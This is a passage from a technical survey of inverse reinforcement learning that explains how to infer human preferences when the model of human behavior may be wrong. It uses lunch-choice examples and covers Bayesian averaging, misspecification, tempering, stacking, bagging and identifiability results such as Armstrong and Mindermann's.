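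In another experiment, participants without this background wrote their own explanations, 31 people for the donut store episode and 40 for the detour. Few explanations fell outside the categories the model could represent. For both episodes, the same three of the four properties scored highest in the model and among the participants. False beliefs and simple preferences also scored above temptation for the model and the participants alike. Temptation scores lower in the model because it produces these routes only for a narrow range of utilities, so it predicts them poorly when averaged over all utilities.

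In the last experiment, 54 percent of 50 people favored the cafe after seeing the three episodes. That figure and the model's 0.59 measure different things. If every participant had been 59 percent confident in the cafe and had given the likelier answer, all 50 would have chosen it. The 7-point margin around 54 percent also includes an even split. The other two experiments are better evidence that people explain behavior with the same kinds of causes as the model. None of the three can show that the inferred preferences are correct, because the agent in the pictures has no preferences to check them against. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgment is a priority.

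### What the person notices

Someone can also plan well with a picture of the situation that leaves something out. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, infer the reward together with this simplified picture. In their example, a woman prefers a bakery to a fast food place. The bakery is in a courtyard that she could reach through an unlocked building, but she doesn't realize the building is open, so she buys her coffee at the fast food place.

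The test of joint inference used simulated mazes with two goals, pink and yellow, where some walls contain gaps that a walker may not notice. In one case, the walker prefers pink and doesn't notice the gaps. It can reach pink without using a gap in only one of three mazes, so it visits pink once and yellow twice. A standard learner, which assumes that the walker sees every gap, confidently concludes that it prefers yellow. The joint learner correctly infers that it prefers pink, because a walker that prefers pink and doesn't notice the gaps is the only one of the four combinations of preference and awareness that explains all three walks without appealing to noise. If the walker doesn't notice the gaps, its two visits to yellow contain no information about its preference.

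When the simulated walker did notice the gaps, the joint learner performed about as well as the standard one, so considering that the walker might have missed them lowered accuracy only slightly. Rane and colleagues also showed the walks to 100 people and asked which goal the walker preferred and whether it knew about the gaps. The participants' answers about preference were much closer to the joint learner's than to the standard learner's.

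For the general case, Rane and colleagues use a known bound on how much reward the learner's policy can lose when it ignores the person's simplified picture:

loss ≤ γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × (largest difference between true and imagined transition probabilities)

The difference is summed over next states, for the state and action where that sum is largest. The multiplier γ / (1 − γ)² is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so a small misunderstanding can in principle have a large effect in tasks where long foresight matters. This is only an upper limit, and the maze results are better evidence that the problem arises in practice.

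*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* describes a case where even a flexible reward can't make up for a wrong behavior model. A simulated driver tends not to notice ice and slides over two icy patches about equally often. The standard learner could adjust the noise level, the rate of random actions, the discount factor and a bonus for driving on ice between traffic cones. Its best fit still produced a driver that went mainly over one of the patches and sometimes failed to reach the destination. This is encouraging for joint inference, since observed behavior is evidence for a model that predicts it well over one that predicts it badly.

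However, the same experiments assume that the reward is known and infer only the driver's attention, leaving joint inference for later work. Even with the reward known, some habits are hard to recover. A tendency to ignore parked cars barely shows in behavior, because the penalty for hitting one is so large that the simulated driver attends to them anyway.

### How far ahead the person plans

People also fail because planning is hard. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person who searches for a plan until a random budget runs out, follows the most promising partial plan, and searches again when that plan ends or something unexpected happens. The learner keeps a set of hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan. As it observes new actions, it extends the hypotheses, gives more weight to those that match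 the behavior, and replaces the unlikely ones.

One of their test problems is a maze in which a player needs keys to reach one of three gems. A short-sighted player can use up a key on the first door and then be unable to open the second. Ordinary Bayesian IRL handles such mistakes poorly. In one episode the player turns back to fetch a second key, which is strong evidence that the player wants the blue gem, but the standard method still favors the yellow one because undoing an earlier move is fairly likely under Boltzmann noise. Over ten episodes, the new method's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with those of eight human judges, compared with 0.51 for the standard method, even though the standard method had access to the player's route in advance when computing its policies.

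The gain in accuracy is less clear. Three quarters of the way through an episode in the gem maze, the new method ranked the right goal first 74 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the baseline with advance knowledge of the route. Without that knowledge, the baseline did no better than chance, mostly because it couldn't finish computing its policies. Much of the advantage therefore comes from planning with less computation, not from a more accurate account of human error. On episodes from five real people, the new method was right 79 percent of the time in the gem maze and 73 percent of the time in a word puzzle with five possible goals. The method doesn't infer how persistent the person is, because the parameters of the search budget are fixed in advance.

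Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer the budget too. In their opening example, an agent prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find, but goes to the blue one when the route to the orange one is hard to work out. The Boltzmann model can't explain the change if both routes to the orange star are equally long, because its probabilities depend on how good an option is and not on how hard it is to discover. For each person i, Jacob and colleagues choose reward parameters θ and budget parameters η_i that maximize the sum over all observed actions of

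log Σ_b P(b | η_i) × P(a | s, R_θ, b),

where b is the planning budget. The formula sums over budgets but returns a single best reward, so it is only half of the averaging described above. The learner hedges across planning depths and then reports one reward without saying how uncertain it is.

Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents in a maze with five exits, each worth an unknown amount. It recovered the agents' budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44 percent of their moves, compared with 20 percent for a Boltzmann model. They attribute the remaining errors to the inferred values of the exits. So even in this best case, where the data came from exactly the kind of agent the method assumes, it was much easier to infer how the agents planned than what they wanted.

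The gains were much smaller with real people. Inferring the budget predicted human chess moves with about 44.2 percent accuracy, compared with 43.8 percent for an established way of modeling players of different strength. In a game where one player describes a color and another picks it out, the method was 0.1 points better than a Boltzmann model when the researchers grouped players by skill, and 0.8 points worse when they grouped rounds by difficulty. The inferred budgets made sense, since they were larger for stronger chess players and for games with more time. But neither test could show that joint inference finds the right reward. In chess, the goal was known, and the researchers had learned how good each position was before fitting the budgets.

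Letting planning depth vary can also make the reward harder to identify. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) study several experts who share a reward but have different, unknown discount factors. They note that more rewards are compatible with the experts' behavior when the learner doesn't know these factors.

Kim and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by learning the reward first, giving their four planning depths equal weight in every state, and only then fitting how depth varies while people cross a road or overtake. What they learn about a person's foresight therefore never changes the inferred reward. Training everything together imitated people less well. Their reward correlated with the standard method's reward at 0.75 for people crossing the road and 0.86 on the highway. Two runs of their own method agreed only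 slightly better, at about 0.80 and 0.87, so changing the assumption about foresight changed the reward little more than rerunning the same method did.

Kim and colleagues' results also show why better prediction is weak evidence of a better reward. A plain imitation model, which infers no reward, predicted 69 percent of actions on the road and 79 percent on the highway, while their method predicted 65 and 72 percent.

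### Candidates written by a language model

In all the systems so far, researchers wrote the list of possible goals and limitations by hand. *AutoToM* (2025) uses a language model instead. Given a story about someone's behavior, the language model suggests a few possible values for each hidden variable, such as what the person believes, and the system removes those that don't fit. The language model also estimates the probabilities that connect the variables, and the system uses these in an ordinary Bayesian calculation to infer the hidden variables. It can therefore easily consider explanations that no researcher thought to include. But because the same language model supplies both the candidates and the likelihoods, both may be wrong in the same way if it misunderstands a kind of behavior.

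Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, get the likelihoods from a planner instead. A robot arm watches a person do a task one to three times, for example placing utensils upright in a pot in order of size. A language model that can process images writes short programs that might describe the intended task. A planner then works out how someone with that intention would plausibly act, and the score of each program depends on how well this matches the demonstration:

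P(movement | program) = Σ_plans P(movement | plan) × P(plan | program)

The language model receives the scores and writes improved programs. In new scenes with different objects, the robot's success rate was higher than that of systems that used a language model and a planner without this scoring, by 34 percentage points after one demonstration and 28 after three.

This is the strongest practical result among these systems, though the hedging is mainly over intentions. The behavior model is always a planner with Boltzmann noise, both in the choice of plan and in the movement. That is probably good enough for someone deliberately showing a robot what to do. A person who gives in to temptation or misunderstands the situation would be a harder case, which the experiments don't cover.

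### Collecting data that separates the candidates

How much the learner can infer depends a lot on the situations in which it observes people. The undecided learner in the lunch example could ask the person to order a week ahead, when temptation is presumably weak. Suppose both models predict that people ordering this early choose the lunch they prefer 90 percent of the time. A single advance order of salad would raise the probability that the person prefers salad from 0.48 to 0.89, a bigger change than all four lunches produced.

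The advance order needs its own likelihood, because the person chooses differently when ordering in advance. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) applies this principle to robot training. The robot first learns from ordinary demonstrations, in which people may neglect some aspects of the task. It then asks for more demonstrations and directs the person's attention to the aspects it is still unsure about. It fits a separate set of rationality constants to each group of demonstrations but assumes the same reward for both. Treating all the demonstrations alike would assume that the person paid equal attention to everything throughout.

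Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, show how to choose the situations systematically. They rank each possible test by its expected information gain:

uncertainty before the test − expected uncertainty after it,

with uncertainty measured as entropy. Their tests are branching puzzles in which a simulated player pays to reveal hidden payoffs before choosing a path. The unknowns are how many steps ahead the player plans and how many revealed payoffs the player can remember. No puzzle was best for every purpose, so a researcher has to decide which unknown matters most. Dubey and colleagues treat the payoffs as known and infer only the player's limitations. For reward inference, the same calculation would have to favor tests that reduce uncertainty about the reward, even if they leave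 the behavior model unresolved.

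## What averaging guarantees, and how it fails when every candidate is wrong

Whatever a person does, a learner that averages over its candidate library predicts their behavior almost as well as the best candidate in the library would have. To see why, score the predictions by log loss, so that each action adds −ln(the probability the learner gave that action just before it happened). Over the whole record D, these losses add up to −ln P(D), where

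P(D) = Σ_M P(M) × P(D | M).

A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so for every candidate M

P(D) ≥ P(M) × P(D | M).

Taking logarithms and changing signs gives

−ln P(D) ≤ −ln P(D | M) + ln(1 / P(M)).

*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) derives the bound the same way. The last term is the most that averaging can add to the total loss over the whole record, however long, compared with using M alone. For two equally weighted models, it is ln 2, or about 0.69.

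After three cakes and one salad, the average of the two lunch models has a total log loss of 2.89, compared with 2.60 for Model B (temptation) and 3.30 for Model A (noisy choice). After 30 cakes and 10 salads, the average's total is 23.86 and Model B's is 23.19, so the gap has grown only to 0.67. Using a large library also adds little prediction loss. With 390,625 equally weighted candidates, the average's total loss exceeds the best candidate's by at most 12.9.

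Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, point out that the average can't predict better overall than the best single candidate, and that this can be a real limitation. They predicted the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time, using either the previous character or the previous two. The simpler model did better for about the first 100,000 characters. The average gave it most of the weight until about character 310,000, because the two-character model first had to make up its early losses. This delay added about 40,000 bits to the average's total loss. Their remedy is to put the prior on sequences of models, which allows for a switch partway through. The same delay could presumably occur with a person who gradually becomes a better planner while learning a task.

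Nothing in the bound concerns the reward. A similar inequality does hold for rewards,

P(R | D) ≥ P(M | D) × P(R | D, M),

but it contains the weight of M after seeing the data, where the bound for predictions has the prior weight. If the data drive down the weight of the one model that would have led to the right reward, the inequality offers almost no protection.

### When averaging finds the right reward

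A guarantee about the inferred reward needs two conditions. The library must contain the pair of reward and behavior model that produced the data, with a prior probability above zero. The reward must also be identifiable, meaning that every pair with a different reward predicts different behavior from the true pair in the situations the learner observes. Pairs that share the true reward can make identical predictions without affecting the guarantee.

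With a finite library and independent choices, the posterior probability of the true reward then approaches 1. Each action adds

ln(P(action | true pair) / P(action | other pair))

to the log odds between the two pairs, and this is positive on average if the true pair is producing the actions. With enough data, the true pair overtakes any pair that predicts differently, whatever the prior odds were.

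A similar result holds for continuous parameters, and it also applies to the stated uncertainty. If the model is correct, smooth and identifiable, a 95 percent posterior interval contains the true value about 95 percent of the time in large samples. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) reviews this result before turning to wrong models.

### Where the posterior goes when the true pair is missing

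If no pair in the library is right, the posterior generally concentrates on the pair closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let p(a) be the true probability of action a and q(a) the probability that a candidate gives it. Then

KL = Σ_a p(a) × ln(p(a) / q(a)).

A candidate's KL divergence from the truth is the extra log loss per action that a learner should expect if it predicts with the candidate instead of the truth. It is zero only if the two make the same predictions. On average, each action shifts the log odds between two candidates by the difference in their KL divergences, so every candidate except the closest loses probability exponentially fast. "Closest" refers only to predicted behavior, so the closest pair of behavior model and reward can still contain the wrong reward.

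Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that the posterior ends up confined to a certain set of parameter values. This set contains only the true value if the model is correct, but it can contain several values if the model is wrong, and the posterior then need not converge.

Kleijn and van der Vaart showed that when a single value is closest, the posterior approaches a normal curve around that value. Its width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, just as it would under a correct model, so a narrow posterior is not evidence that the model is right. In their example, the learner assumes that measurements have a variance of 1 when the true variance is σ². If σ is 3, a 95 percent interval contains the closest value only about 49 percent of the time, and this percentage falls toward zero as σ grows. Even an interval with correct coverage would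 describe only the closest value, which may be far from what the person wants.

More data won't generally help when every candidate model is wrong. Jewson's (2026) review of the field, *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, contrasts a wrong model with a wrong prior, whose influence fades as the sample grows.

### Forty lunches from a cake lover neither model describes

With only Models A and B in the library, 30 cakes and 10 salads gave a probability of 0.976 for "prefers salad". Suppose this record came from someone who prefers cake but buys salad by mistake one time in four. The cake lovers in both models make this mistake less often, so the library doesn't contain this person. The learner starts with a prior of 1/4 on each pair.

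| Pair | Predicted cake rate | KL divergence from the truth | Likelihood relative to the best pair | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers salad, Model B | 75% | 0 | 1 | 0.976 |
| Prefers cake, Model A | 90% | 0.092 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| Prefers cake, Model B | 95% | 0.225 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Prefers salad, Model A | 10% | 1.191 | 2 × 10⁻²¹ | about 0 |

Because the record matches the true cake rate exactly, each relative likelihood is exp(−40 × KL). The winning pair predicts the 75 percent cake rate perfectly but has the wrong reward. Its log loss for the reward is 3.7, much worse than the 0.69 of a learner that ignored the lunches.

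Averaging is worse here than using Model A alone, which would have found the right preference, but better than using Model B alone, which has a log loss of 9.0.

This record isn't unusual. If this person's lunches are independent, about 90 percent of 40-lunch records would lead the learner to favor salad, and 56 percent would lead it to assign salad a probability of at least 97 percent. A library of wrong models can still lead the learner to the right reward. A cake lover who errs less than about one time in six is closer to Model A's cake lover than to Model B's salad lover, so the learner would eventually infer that person's preference correctly.

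How much the mistake matters depends on how the learner's conclusion is used. A cafeteria that only needs to know how much cake to bake could still rely on it, but an assistant that orders lunch for the person would wrongly order salad.

Any method that uses only these lunches and this library has to treat this person and Model B's salad lover alike, so it can't be right about both, though it can become less confident about each. Checking the models' fit on the same lunches wouldn't reveal the problem either, and adding the missing model of this person to the library would, as before, only leave the learner undecided.

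### Near-certainty by chance

In the example, one pair fits better than all the others, but Bayesian weights can become just as extreme when two wrong candidates fit equally well. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) illustrates this with a fair coin and two wrong models, one with a 40 percent chance of heads and the other with 60 percent. A posterior near one half would seem appropriate, since the models are equally wrong. However, with 1,000 tosses, only 27 percent of datasets leave both models with a probability above 1 percent, and with a million tosses fewer than 1 percent do. In nearly every large dataset, chance makes the learner almost certain of one of the two models.

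Having one model be slightly better doesn't fix this quickly. If the models predict 42 and 60 percent, the 42 percent model is closer to the truth and eventually gets nearly all the probability. But after 1,000 tosses, the worse model still gets a probability above 0.99 in 14.8 percent of datasets.

Yang and Zhu investigated why Bayesian analyses of DNA so often assign probabilities near 100 percent to conflicting evolutionary trees. They simulated sequences of 10,000 sites and analyzed them with a slightly wrong model of how DNA changes. In 16.6 percent of the datasets, the analysis gave a wrong tree a probability above 99 percent. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) likewise finds that near-certainty about one model can become near-certainty about another when the dataset changes slightly.

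The lunch models can produce the same effect. If a cake lover errs one time in six, their choices differ almost equally from what Model A predicts for a cake lover and what Model B predicts for a salad lover. About 70 percent of 1,000-lunch records would make the learner more than 99 percent sure of the person's preference, and it would settle on cake and salad about equally often.

### Three repairs

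Statisticians have proposed several ways to make Bayesian conclusions more robust when the model is wrong. The table applies three of them to the cake lover who errs one time in four.

| Method | "Prefers salad" after 40 lunches | After 400 in the same proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary averaging | 0.976 | above 0.999 |
| Tempering, η = 0.5 | 0.86 | above 0.999 |
| Tempering, η = 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.976 |
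| Stacking | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| Bagging, resamples as large as the record | 0.85 | above 0.999 |
| Bagging, smaller resamples (16 and 89 lunches) | 0.68 | 0.96 |

Tempering raises the likelihood to a power η, usually between 0 and 1:

P(R, M | D) ∝ P(D | R, M)^η × P(R, M).

At η = 1 this is ordinary Bayes, and at η = 0 the learner ignores the data. With η = 0.1, 40 lunches count as much as 4 in the same proportion, so the learner is undecided again. But 400 lunches then count as 40, and the learner again reaches the wrong conclusion. A learner could prevent this by lowering η as the record grows, so that the data never count for more than 4 lunches. But it would then always be undecided about a salad lover who really does give in to temptation.

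In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) propose SafeBayes, a rule for choosing η from the data. For each trial value of η, the learner goes through the record in order and predicts each observation from the earlier ones. It adds up the expected log loss of predicting with a single candidate drawn at random from the tempered posterior, then keeps the η with the lowest total. Scoring the averaged prediction instead tends to pick an η near 1, which leaves the posterior almost untempered.

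They tested the rule on curve fitting with a model that assumed equal noise everywhere, but about half the points had no noise at all. As data accumulated, ordinary Bayes moved to more and more complicated curves, although the simplest curve was closest to the truth in KL divergence. In one run with 100 points, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted well. So in large model classes, ordinary Bayes may not even converge to the closest candidate. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) also shows that this convergence needs extra assumptions.

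For the lunches, SafeBayes should leave η close to 1, because one pair already predicts perfectly and shifting probability to the others would make the predictions worse. Other ways of choosing the exponent have a similar problem. According to Jewson, they have mostly aimed to state the right uncertainty about the closest parameter value, and here the closest pair contains the wrong reward.

Stacking drops the posterior weights and chooses whichever weights make the combined prediction best. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, choose weights w_M that are at least zero and sum to 1, so as to maximize

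Σ_i ln( Σ_M w_M × P(aᵢ | all the other actions, M) ).

Leaving the action being predicted out of the fit keeps a flexible model from getting credit for data it has already fitted. In one demonstration, the data come from a normal distribution centered at 3.4, and the eight candidates are centered at the whole numbers from 1 to 8. Ordinary averaging eventually puts all its weight on the candidate at 3. Stacking mixes several candidates and predicts better, except in very small samples. Adding copies of one candidate pulls ordinary averaging toward it but leaves the stacked prediction unchanged, which is useful if the candidates include more variants of one type of behavior model than of another.

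Stacking also removes the instability for the cake lover who errs one time in six. With many lunches, its weights settle at about 0.56 for Model A and 0.44 for Model B, because that mixture reproduces the cake rate. But these weights are chosen to predict lunches, so there is no reason to read 0.44 as the probability that the person wants salad.

For the cake lover who errs one time in four, stacking makes things worse. Model B alone predicts the right cake rate, so it gets practically all the weight, and the probability of "prefers salad" rises above 0.999. Stacking the four pairs of model and preference separately doesn't help, because many mixtures predict 75 percent cake, including one of 81 percent Model A cake lovers and 19 percent Model A salad lovers. The total weight on "prefers salad" can be anything from 0.19 to 1 without changing the score. Stacking chooses weights by how well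 the mixture predicts behavior, so it can't correct a mistake about preferences when the predictions are already perfect.

Bagging measures how much the posterior would change if the data had turned out slightly differently. The learner draws a new dataset from the record with replacement, so some lunches appear twice and others not at all. It computes the ordinary posterior on that dataset, repeats both steps about 100 times and averages the posteriors. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, analyze two equally wrong models, where the ordinary posterior probability of each goes to 0 or 1 at random. If each resample is as large as the original dataset, the bagged probability is instead equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so only about 2 percent of large datasets give either model a probability above 99 percent. If the resample size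 grows more slowly than the dataset size but faster than its square root, the bagged probability approaches one half.

Huggins and Miller suggest a default resample size of N^0.95, where N is the number of observations, or N^0.75 if the models are probably quite wrong and there is plenty of data. When one of the models is correct, bagging is only slightly more cautious than ordinary Bayes.

Of the three repairs, bagging seems the most useful default when the models may be wrong, because it reduces confidence most when the evidence depends on a few observations. With resamples of 16 lunches, it lowers the probability of the wrong preference, salad, from 0.976 to 0.68. Salad is still the more probable preference, and with 400 lunches its probability is high again because the resamples consistently support the same false conclusion. The theory also assumes independent observations, but steps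 within one walk or drive depend on each other. A learner should probably resample whole episodes instead, though Huggins and Miller leave the analysis of dependent data to future work.

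## When two candidates explain the behavior equally well

Two different pairings of a reward with a behavior model can predict exactly the same behavior, and then observing more of that behavior won't distinguish them. This happened in the lunch example when a third candidate was added to the library, Model C, a careless person who picks the preferred lunch 75 percent of the time. A careless cake lover then makes cake and salad choices at the same rates as Model B's tempted salad lover. The table gives each of the six pairs a prior of 1/6 and assumes the person chooses three cakes for every salad.

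| Pair | Predicted cake rate | After 4 lunches | After 40 | After 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers cake, Model A | 90% | 0.215 | 0.012 | about 0 |
| Prefers cake, Model B | 95% | 0.126 | 0.0001 | about 0 |
| Prefers cake, Model C | 75% | 0.311 | 0.494 | 0.500 |
| Prefers salad, Model A | 10% | 0.003 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Prefers salad, Model B | 75% | 0.311 | 0.494 | 0.500 |
| Prefers salad, Model C | 25% | 0.035 | about 0 | about 0 |
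| **Total for "prefers cake"** | | **0.652** | **0.506** | **0.500** |

The learner becomes less sure of the preference as the record grows, because the extra lunches only eliminate the other four pairs. For the two that remain,

P(cake, C | D) / P(salad, B | D) = P(cake, C) / P(salad, B)

for any record D, since their likelihoods are equal and cancel. Unlike with the two wrong coin models, chance can't push the learner toward either pair, and tempering and bagging don't change the ratio either.

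The prior therefore determines how probable each explanation is. If a researcher thinks tempted salad lovers are three times as common as careless cake lovers, the probability of "prefers salad" approaches 0.75 and stays there. Data about other people can inform this prior. For instance, the Dutch snack experiment favors temptation over plain carelessness because people switched mostly toward unhealthy snacks, though less often than Model B predicts.

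Despite such a tie, an assistant may be able to choose an action that is acceptable under both rewards.

### Every reward fits every behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a researcher can't avoid choosing a library by letting the learner search all possible behavior models and prefer the simplest explanation. They call a behavior model a planner, written p, and assume that the learner already knows the person's policy π in every situation, so further observation can't help.

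For any reward R and any policy π, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return π. Without assumptions about the planner, behavior therefore rules out no reward.

This ignorance can be expensive. Regret is how much reward a policy loses compared with the best available policy. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues, which says that for any policy π the learner might follow,

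largest regret of π over all rewards ≥ ½ × (largest regret of any policy under any reward).

An assistant that orders lunch by tossing a coin reaches this limit, because it orders the wrong lunch half the time whatever the person prefers. If it always ordered cake instead, it could be wrong every time.

The usual way around such results is to prefer simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it (its Kolmogorov complexity). No pair can be much simpler than the policy, because running the planner on the reward produces the policy. But three degenerate pairs come very close to this minimum:

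- a constant planner, which returns π whatever the reward is, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a fully rational planner, with a reward of 1 for doing exactly what π does and 0 for anything else
- an anti-rational planner, which always takes the worst action, with the negative of that reward

Suppose someone buys cake on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday and salad on Thursday. Under the constant planner, this person has no preferences about lunch, so an assistant has no reason to order anything in particular. Under the rational planner, they wanted exactly those lunches on those days, so an assistant would copy any mistakes. Under the anti-rational planner, they hated every choice, so an assistant would avoid all of them.

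Favoring simpler explanations also doesn't separate the true pair from its mirror image. The planner −p, defined by −p(R) = p(−R), produces the same policy with the reward −R as p does with R, and the two minus signs add very little to the program's length. An assistant that maximized −R would bring about whatever the person likes least. In the lunch example, the mirror image of Model A picks the less preferred lunch 90 percent of the time. If a learner adds the mirror image of every model to its library, with the same weight as the original, the probability of "prefers cake" is exactly 0.5 after any record.

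The remaining premise, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer as a conjecture, is that any pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable pair has to specify which behavior is a mistake and how big the mistake is, including why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They argue that such judgments add information that isn't in the policy, because people disagree about them. In studies they cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. If the conjecture is true, a learner that prefers simplicity will choose a degenerate pair over a reasonable one.

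### How much this rules out

The conjecture is probably the weakest step. A reasonable pair can be very complex and still be part of the simplest way to generate the behavior. If people act by planning toward things they want, the shortest program for their policy might contain those wants and their way of planning, and the degenerate pairs would then have to contain them too.

This objection doesn't rule out the mirror image, which adds only two minus signs to the reasonable pair. How much the mirror image matters depends on how many bits those signs take. Under a prior that halves with each extra bit, a mirror image that needed 10 more bits would be about 1,000 times less probable than the original. Armstrong and Mindermann call two pairs comparable if their complexities differ by at most some constant, and what counts as a small constant depends on the programming language.

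A reviewer for NeurIPS 2018, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, similarly complained that the submitted version's results would be uninformative if its constants were large. The reviewer still considered the insight about simplicity novel and important, and raised the paper's score after the authors defended the claim that reasonable pairs are complex. Another reviewer objected that the paper makes strong claims without any human data.

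A more practical objection is that anti-rational people are implausible, so any sensible prior gives them little weight. If a learner gives Model A a prior of 99 percent and its anti-rational mirror image 1 percent, then for someone who keeps buying mostly cake, the probability of "prefers cake" approaches 99 percent. Further purchases never eliminate the remaining 1 percent, but it will rarely matter.

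Armstrong and Mindermann would agree that such a prior helps. They call it a normative assumption, a belief about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. Observing behavior can't supply such a belief. People constantly judge what others want and where they are irrational, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, and they hope a small set of them would let a learner infer the rest from data.

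Finding a small set of candidates may be difficult. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a learner could still divide the situations into two groups and use the constant planner in one and the rational planner in the other. Penalizing slow programs doesn't exclude the constant planner, because that planner takes about as long to run as the policy.

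The argument is less worrying for a learner with a hand-built library, because the library already contains strong normative assumptions. The remaining ties are ordinary ones, such as the tie between careless cake lovers and tempted salad lovers. The argument is a much bigger problem for anyone who wants to learn both an unrestricted behavior model and the reward from the same data.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the division of behavior into planner and reward. It disputes that people approximately maximize expected utility and that a reward function can represent their preferences. It argues that people have limited cognitive resources, hold values they can't measure against each other, and construct some of their preferences as they go. If that is right, some ties between candidate models may have no correct answer.

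### Ties under a correct behavior model

Even when a learner knows the behavior model, several rewards can explain the behavior equally well. Skalse and Abate prove exactly which rewards do so under each standard model when the learner also knows the environment and the discount factor. For Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy behavior, two rewards give the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping, by moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's expected reward, or by both.

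Suppose a restaurant serves a surprise dessert, which is cake half the time and fruit half the time. A person who values cake and fruit at 1 each will order it as often as a person who values cake at 2 and fruit at 0, because both expect a reward of 1.

Optimal behavior leaves more of the reward undetermined, since the reward can change in any way that keeps the same actions best. If someone always picks cake from a menu of cake, salad and soup, their choices don't show whether they would rather have salad or soup. And if several actions are tied for best but the person uses only some of them, the learner may not even recover all the best policies.

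For the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models, these ties are harmless if the learner uses the reward in the environment where it observed the person, because all the tied rewards rank policies in the same order there. In a different environment, they may rank policies differently. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the transition probabilities, however small, tied rewards can be as far apart as possible on a distance scale from 0 to 1. The same holds for any change in the discount factor, as long as actions have some effect on what happens next.

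The dessert example shows how a tiny change in probability can matter so much. Adding 1,000 to the reward for cake and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for fruit doesn't change the dessert's expected reward while the two are equally likely. If the kitchen starts serving cake 51 percent of the time, the same adjustment raises it by 20. A prior that makes such extreme rewards improbable should reduce the typical error a lot, though it doesn't change the worst case.

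Restricting the form of the reward can remove some ties. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) considers rewards that depend only on the current state, for the closely related soft-optimal model. Behavior then determines the reward up to an added constant, provided that no function h except a constant makes

h(s) − γ × (expected h of the next state)

the same for every action in each state. This only helps if the person's reward really doesn't depend on the action.

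Hyperbolic discounting makes the problem worse. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits has a reward of 30. The person divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t. At the start, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so they join. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home.

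It isn't obvious whether the best policy for this person is to exercise or go home, so a researcher has to decide. Skalse and Abate prove that when people discount non-exponentially, their behavior generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the optimal policy. This is a problem for temptation models like the one Evans and colleagues use, because the result holds even with unlimited data and the right behavior model.

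### Confirmation bias or good learning

Ties between behavior models also affect how psychologists interpret real experiments. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people learn more from results that confirm their choices. *Bias or Optimality?* (Godara, 2025) shows that people who learn optimally can appear to have this bias.

In the task, a person chooses repeatedly between two options, each of which pays 1 or 0 with a fixed, unknown probability. After each choice, the person sees what both options paid. Researchers usually assume that people update their estimate of each option by

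new estimate = old estimate + α × (payoff − old estimate),

where α is the learning rate. They fit constant learning rates, with separate values for good and bad news. Confirmation bias means a higher rate for good news about the chosen option and for bad news about the other one.

An optimal Bayesian learner that starts out treating every payoff probability as equally likely follows the same equation with α = 1/(t + 3), where t is the number of payoffs it has already seen from that option. This rate is the same for good and bad news, but it falls with each payoff, from 1/3 to 1/4 to 1/5. When Godara simulated such learners and fitted the usual model to their choices, the fitted rates showed confirmation bias. This happens because falling learning rates and confirmation bias both reduce switching between options, and a model with constant rates can reproduce the infrequent switching only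 by making the rates unequal.

Godara then compared the models on human choices from a 2017 experiment by Palminteri and colleagues. The confirmation-bias model fitted better, with an average negative log-likelihood of 6.9 versus 9.5 for the Bayesian model (lower is better). But it has three free parameters, while the Bayesian model has one. After a standard penalty for extra parameters, the Bayesian model was slightly ahead, at 22.1 versus 23.3, and it was the best for most participants. These averages are close, given standard deviations above 10 across participants. Godara doesn't conclude that people are Bayesian, and notes that there is no straightforward way to penalize complexity.

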